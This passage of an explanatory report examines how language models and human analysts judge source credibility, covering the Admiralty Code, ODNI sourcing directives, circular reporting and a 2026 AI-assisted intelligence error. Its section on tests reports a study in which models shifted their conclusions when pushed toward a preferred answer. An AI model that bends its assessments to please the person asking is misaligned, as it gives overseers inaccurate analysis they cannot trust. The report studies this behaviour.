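Speed is another problem. The Pravda network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, according to Lawfare. If an operator opened five new sites a week and GDI took four weeks to list each one, about 20 unlisted sites would be online at any time, and a search would need to return only one of them to expose an agent to the operator's articles.

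Filtering by a list also removes an excluded outlet's true reports, some of which are unusually informative. Suppose a state outlet would admit damage to a refinery 20% of the time if the damage were real and 1% of the time if it were not. Its admission would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and raise the probability of damage from 50% to 95%. A model that never receives the admission stays at 50%. Pan and colleagues also argue for keeping low-rated documents and labelling them, because the ratings are sometimes wrong.

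Someone then has to decide what goes on the list. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik through sanctions, which at least come from public authorities, but governments impose sanctions for reasons other than accuracy. A private list is easier to update but harder for the public to challenge. Einarsson and colleagues worry that any approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it. They suggest having independent experts label sources or letting users choose which sites a search may use.

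Evrópuvefur prompted the model to prefer a list of trusted sites, but this raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Experts still objected to at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-based answers they reviewed. Restricting the model to Evrópuvefur's own archive improved trust more, but most of the archive dated from 2011 to 2013. When the archive didn't cover a question, the model declined to answer, which is arguably the right behavior for a public service.

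The Icelandic study also shows how hard it is to test any of these remedies. Across 287 web-based answers, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. When the researchers repeated the questions a few days later with nearly the same prompt but a different output format, it cited RÚV 50 times. Researchers comparing answers from before and after they introduced a new list could easily mistake a change like that for the list's effect.

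Adding good sources may help more than removing bad ones. Einarsson and colleagues suggest including Evrópuvefur's archive among the sites that the open search prioritises. AI companies could also pay the newspapers that block their crawlers, since FDD (2026) attributes the blocking to the lack of payment. Neither step would help with an invented event, where the model has to recognise that it has found only one party's unsupported claim and tell the reader so.

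## What does this mean for intelligence analysis?

Intelligence analysts work under written rules for weighing conflicting reports. The rules include steps that models did poorly in many of the news experiments, such as judging a source separately from its evidence and tracing a claim to its origin. Analysts don't always do these steps well either.

### Two grades for every report

The Admiralty Code rates each report with a letter for its source and a number for its information. It goes back to British naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War, and NATO members and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) use it today.

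| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

The letter depends on the source's record and its ability to know what it claims, while the number depends on how well the information fits with other evidence. Neither grade should influence the other, so a source with a perfect record can get A5 for a story that contradicts all the other evidence, and a source that often lies can get E1 for a story that other sources have confirmed.

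An F means that a source's reliability cannot be judged, and a 6 means the same for the truth of a report. A new Telegram channel gets an F, while a channel that has invented stories for years gets an E. Software that converted the letters into scores from 1 to 6 would wrongly rank the new channel below the one that invents stories.

People find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied grades from a US Army field exercise in the 1960s and found that most pairs matched, as in A1 or B2, and that B2 was by far the most common. Some matching is reasonable because good sources are right more often, but the grades don't help a reader choose between reports if nearly all of them are B2. In 1975, Samet asked Army officers how likely graded reports were to be true. Their answers for the same grade varied widely, and the number influenced them more than the letter.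 Both studies are about half a century old, so they may not describe analysts today.

Models also seem to have difficulty judging a source separately from its information. In Liao and Cao's experiment, a respected outlet's name outweighed the quality of an article's sourcing. In Admiralty terms, a good letter for the source's reliability would improve the number for the information's credibility.

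The Code also doesn't specify how a reader should combine the grades. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes explicit rules. In its example, an officer rates how credible a message about submarines would be under different background facts, then revises those ratings using the rule for the source's letter grade, D.

Without such a rule, analysts and readers can easily count a source's record twice. Suppose the prior odds are even and the record justifies a likelihood ratio of 4, so the probability is 80%. If the analyst marks the message "probably true" because of that record, and the reader then applies the same ratio again because of the source's good letter grade, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

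### What American analysts must write down

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, requires written descriptions of sources. Its two main directives on these descriptions date from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. Neither directive uses the letter and number grades.

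Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source. The note should cite the most original source available in a usable form, so an analyst who finds a Xinhua claim in a newspaper should normally cite Xinhua. The analyst also describes factors that affect the source's credibility, such as its access to the facts, its motives, its biases and the possibility of deception. ODNI strongly encourages adding a statement about the sources as a whole that explains which ones matter most and which ones corroborate or contradict each other.

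Many claims in a chatbot's answer can be based on pages it didn't cite, so an analyst who pasted the answer and its links into a report could leave out sources that the answer depended on.

The Icelandic experts who reviewed AI-written answers for Einarsson and colleagues had similar expectations. In several of their 77 comments on web sources they had flagged, they asked for the primary source. One reviewer accepted that a page's author was a respected politician but wanted a better source because the politician's writings cited no sources. The Admiralty Code likewise requires analysts to judge the source separately from the information.

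Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, defines the terms analysts use to express probability. They can use the terms below or a parallel set in which, for example, "probable" replaces "likely".

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

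Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst might think a strike likely but have little confidence in that judgment because it rests on one video. ODNI doesn't let analysts put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse them.

A newer standard, from December 2024, covers how to cite open-source material. Federal News Network reports that it includes instructions for citing AI-generated reporting and for describing whether a source is credible. It also calls on agencies to limit sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

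### One origin that looks like many

Circular reporting happens when one claim reaches an analyst by several routes and each seems to confirm the others. The best-known official account of the problem is the 2005 report of a commission that President George W. Bush appointed after the invasion of Iraq to find out why US intelligence had been wrong about the country's weapons. The commission reported that nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons factories came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

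US military intelligence had distributed almost 100 reports from Curveball, a single source. A reader who counted reports instead of sources would have thought there was much more evidence than there was. The commission found that the president's daily briefings had a similar effect, because they repeated claims so often that many reports seemed to corroborate them.

A second defector also seemed to corroborate Curveball's account. US military intelligence had declared this man a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his earlier reporting, which still influenced the national estimate that October. A language model connected to an agency's archive could repeat this mistake if its search returned the old report without the warning. Repetition bias would make the Curveball reports even more dangerous unless the system grouped them by source before the model read them.

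Directive 206's rule about citing the most original source helps here, because analysts who followed it would trace all of Curveball's reports back to Curveball. The rule can't help if an agency conceals where its information came from, or if an analyst doesn't know that two reports share an origin.

### What agencies use language models for

Public information about this is limited. US military and intelligence officials want to use AI for tasks that include analysing the huge volume of raw intelligence, choosing targets, and managing budgets and supplies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which relays reporting by CNN. Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. Officials told CNN that different parts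 of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

The CIA is also keen to move quickly. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they don't change how they work.

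The main rules are in Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Intelligence staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Where relevant, AI systems must also allow analysts to meet Directives 203 and 206. But most of the directive doesn't apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

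A case from the spring of 2026 shows what these rules are meant to prevent. During the war with Iran, the US military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, CNN reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to CNN's account, as relayed in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to examine intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the result as a standard intelligence report.

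Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. They learned only then that AI had helped to produce it, which suggests the report had not made this clear. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, so it is uncertain how far Directive 505 applied.

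The chatbot reportedly made an error about the cargo, and nothing in the account suggests that it trusted the wrong news outlet. The second step is closer to the findings about source credibility, because a doubtful conclusion came to look like an official report. Pradhan and Goley found that models can give weight to messages that only look rigorous, and people may do the same.

Four news organisations reported this incident, but counting them as independent sources would overstate the evidence because all the coverage comes from one investigation by CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, attributes everything about the incident to CNN and its four anonymous sources. Gulf News, which published Menon's article, and The Jerusalem Post do the same.

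The versions also differ slightly. The Jerusalem Post says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, although the analyst was the one who had used the chatbot. A model could easily mistake an error like this for separate reporting. An analyst might grade CNN's reliability as B, but can't grade the information as 1 (confirmed) until another source independently confirms the story.

### Tests on intelligence tasks

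Published experiments in which models apply the Admiralty Code are rare, if there are any. The closest research concerns other kinds of analysis.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 reports about cyberattacks. The models had to extract facts from the reports and supply information about hacking groups, and the researchers checked the output against an existing structured dataset. The models were inconsistent, and their confidence didn't reliably show whether they were right. Adding examples to the prompt or training the models further didn't solve the problem. Real reports were about 100 times as long as the texts in the earlier studies the researchers examined, so short test passages may have made models look better than they were. The tested models are now at least a year and a half old, and the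 comparison with a dataset doesn't show whether human analysts would have been more consistent.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested whether fourteen leading models keep their conclusions under pressure. The models analysed invented data with a known right answer, sometimes with a neutral request and sometimes with a push towards a particular conclusion. Those that were most accurate with neutral requests were often the easiest to sway. The experiment covered data analysis, not conflicting news reports, but if the result carries over, an analyst who asks a model to find evidence of a strike could get a different assessment from one who asks whether a strike took place. An agency that chose its model by accuracy alone might also end up with one of the easiest to sway.

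A broader review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), separates drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. Verified intelligence must let readers trace every claim to a source, give accurate confidence levels, and show where sources disagree. An analyst must also check it for errors and hostile content. No research in the review shows a model fully meeting this standard. In one reviewed study, models could produce structured drafts while sorting and searching for material, but none wrote acceptable reports on who was behind complex attacks.

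A direct test with the Admiralty Code would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write descriptions of five sources, from excellent to poor, and five levels of support for a claim, then have models and working analysts grade all 25 combinations. If the credibility number changes when only the source's record changes, the grader isn't judging the claim separately from the source. Researchers could then add an exact copy of one report, which should never raise a claim's rating from 2 to 1. Until someone does this, any prediction about how models would grade intelligence sources is an inference from the news experiments, many of which used older models or invented sources.

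### A strike, a denial and a video

Suppose three reports appear one morning about an ammunition depot in a country at war. The country's state news agency says no strike took place. An anonymous Telegram channel posts a video of an explosion. A wire service, citing an unnamed official from the attacking country, says a strike hit the depot.

Before checking anything, an analyst might record the following. Another analyst could reasonably choose slightly different grades.

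| Report | Grade | Notes on the source |
|---|---|---|
| The state agency's denial | D6 | The government controls the agency and would probably deny a strike either way. Good evidence of the official position. |
| The channel's video | F6 | Operator, place and date unknown. The footage could be old. Save a copy. |
| The official's claim | F3 | The official has a reason to claim success and may not have direct knowledge. The wire service is a B, but only for what the official said. |

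The last row needs separate judgments of the wire service and the official, because a good wire service will quote an official accurately even when the official isn't truthful. The D in the first row applies only to this subject, and the same agency could get an A for the text of a government decree.

The analyst can then estimate how likely each report would be with and without a strike.

| Report | If there was a strike | If there was not | Likelihood ratio |
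|---|---|---|---|
| The agency denies it | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |
| The channel posts the video | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| The wire service quotes the official | 60% | 20% | 3 |

If the prior odds are even and the reports are independent, the odds of a strike are

1 × 0.95 × 2 × 3 = 5.7

or 85%, which is "very likely" in the terms of Directive 203. But the official may have seen the same video and nothing else. In that case the wire story adds no evidence, the odds fall to 1.9, and the probability is 66%, which is only "likely". If there is a 50% chance that the official relied on the video, the probability is about 72%.

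A model could misjudge each of these reports. Schuster and colleagues found that most models preferred fictional government sources to social media users. If a model treated the state agency's denial as an ordinary government record and gave it a likelihood ratio of 1/6, its estimate of the probability of a strike would fall from 85% to 50%. A model that recognised the agency as state-controlled might avoid this error.

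The danger with the wire story is that the wire service's reputation makes the official seem credible too, much as a respected publication's name made up for weak sourcing in Liao and Cao's experiment.

The main risk with the video is that if ten channels repost it, a model with a repetition bias may count them as ten independent sources. A model that reads only text will also have to judge the video by its caption, which anyone could have written. The language of the analyst's question could matter too, since models' answers on political subjects can change with the language of the prompt.

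The analyst's most useful step is to check the video. Suppose landmarks and shadows show that someone filmed it at the depot that morning. A video that passes these checks might appear 30% of the time if there was a strike and 3% of the time if there wasn't, because depots sometimes explode by accident. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the probability of a strike is about 90%, even if the official added no evidence. A model that stops searching once it finds a direct answer, as in *DRNOISE*, might accept the wire story and never check the video.

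If there is no time for these checks, the analyst could write that a strike is likely, and state in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody has yet established where the video comes from or how the official knows. Directive 206 allows an agency to send out an urgent product before the sourcing is complete, but the agency must reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days.

### The case for using models

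Without software, nobody would read most of this material. The Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis followed published about 5,800 messages a day. At 20 seconds each, reading them would take 32 hours a day, which would fill the working time of four analysts and leave them none to check a video. Even a model that is bad at judging sources could improve the sourcing by finding the 50 posts about the depot and identifying the earliest one.

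Language is another strong argument for using agents, because a team may have no one who reads all the languages that matter in a war, and people tend to prefer sources they can read. One of Einarsson and colleagues' reviewers flagged a web page for being in neither Icelandic nor English. That makes sense for a public website in Iceland, but an analyst with the same habit could miss the best local reporting. *TeleTwin* also found coordinated posts across languages by comparing their meaning. Because an agent's answers can vary with the language of the prompt, an analyst can ask about the same documents in two languages and investigate any disagreement.

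The argument that models are more consistent is more mixed. Samet's officers assigned very different probabilities to the same grade, while a model with fixed instructions might apply one definition to every report. An agency can also test a model on thousands of old reports before relying on it, which isn't practical with a new employee. But models can change their answers when documents are reordered, and the cyber threat study found inconsistency in a task much closer to real analysis. Consistent mistakes can also be worse than random ones. If 20 analysts each misjudge a state agency in a different way, some of their errors will cancel out, but if they all rely on one model, they may all make the same error.

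Some of the newest models handle sources' track records and dependent reports well when the prompt describes them in numbers. A model may therefore be able to do the arithmetic if someone else supplies the track records and works out which reports share an origin. It could also collect and translate the reports, and draft source notes for an analyst to check against the originals.

*ai and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who writes as William Martin, describes intelligence work as delegation. Officials can't watch a missile site themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe it and explain what the observations mean. When the service passes some of that work to a model, the official is one step further from the original source. Notes about where each claim came from then matter more, but a fluent summary can easily leave them out.

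The story of the Chinese ship supports both sides of the debate over faster adoption, because people caught the error before anyone boarded, but only after aircraft had taken off. It doesn't show whether models make intelligence less reliable overall. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct, and people were also misled without chatbots, as they were by Curveball. Agencies could settle this more easily than outside researchers. They could take old reports that later proved true or false, have some analysts grade them with a model and others without one, and compare the errors.
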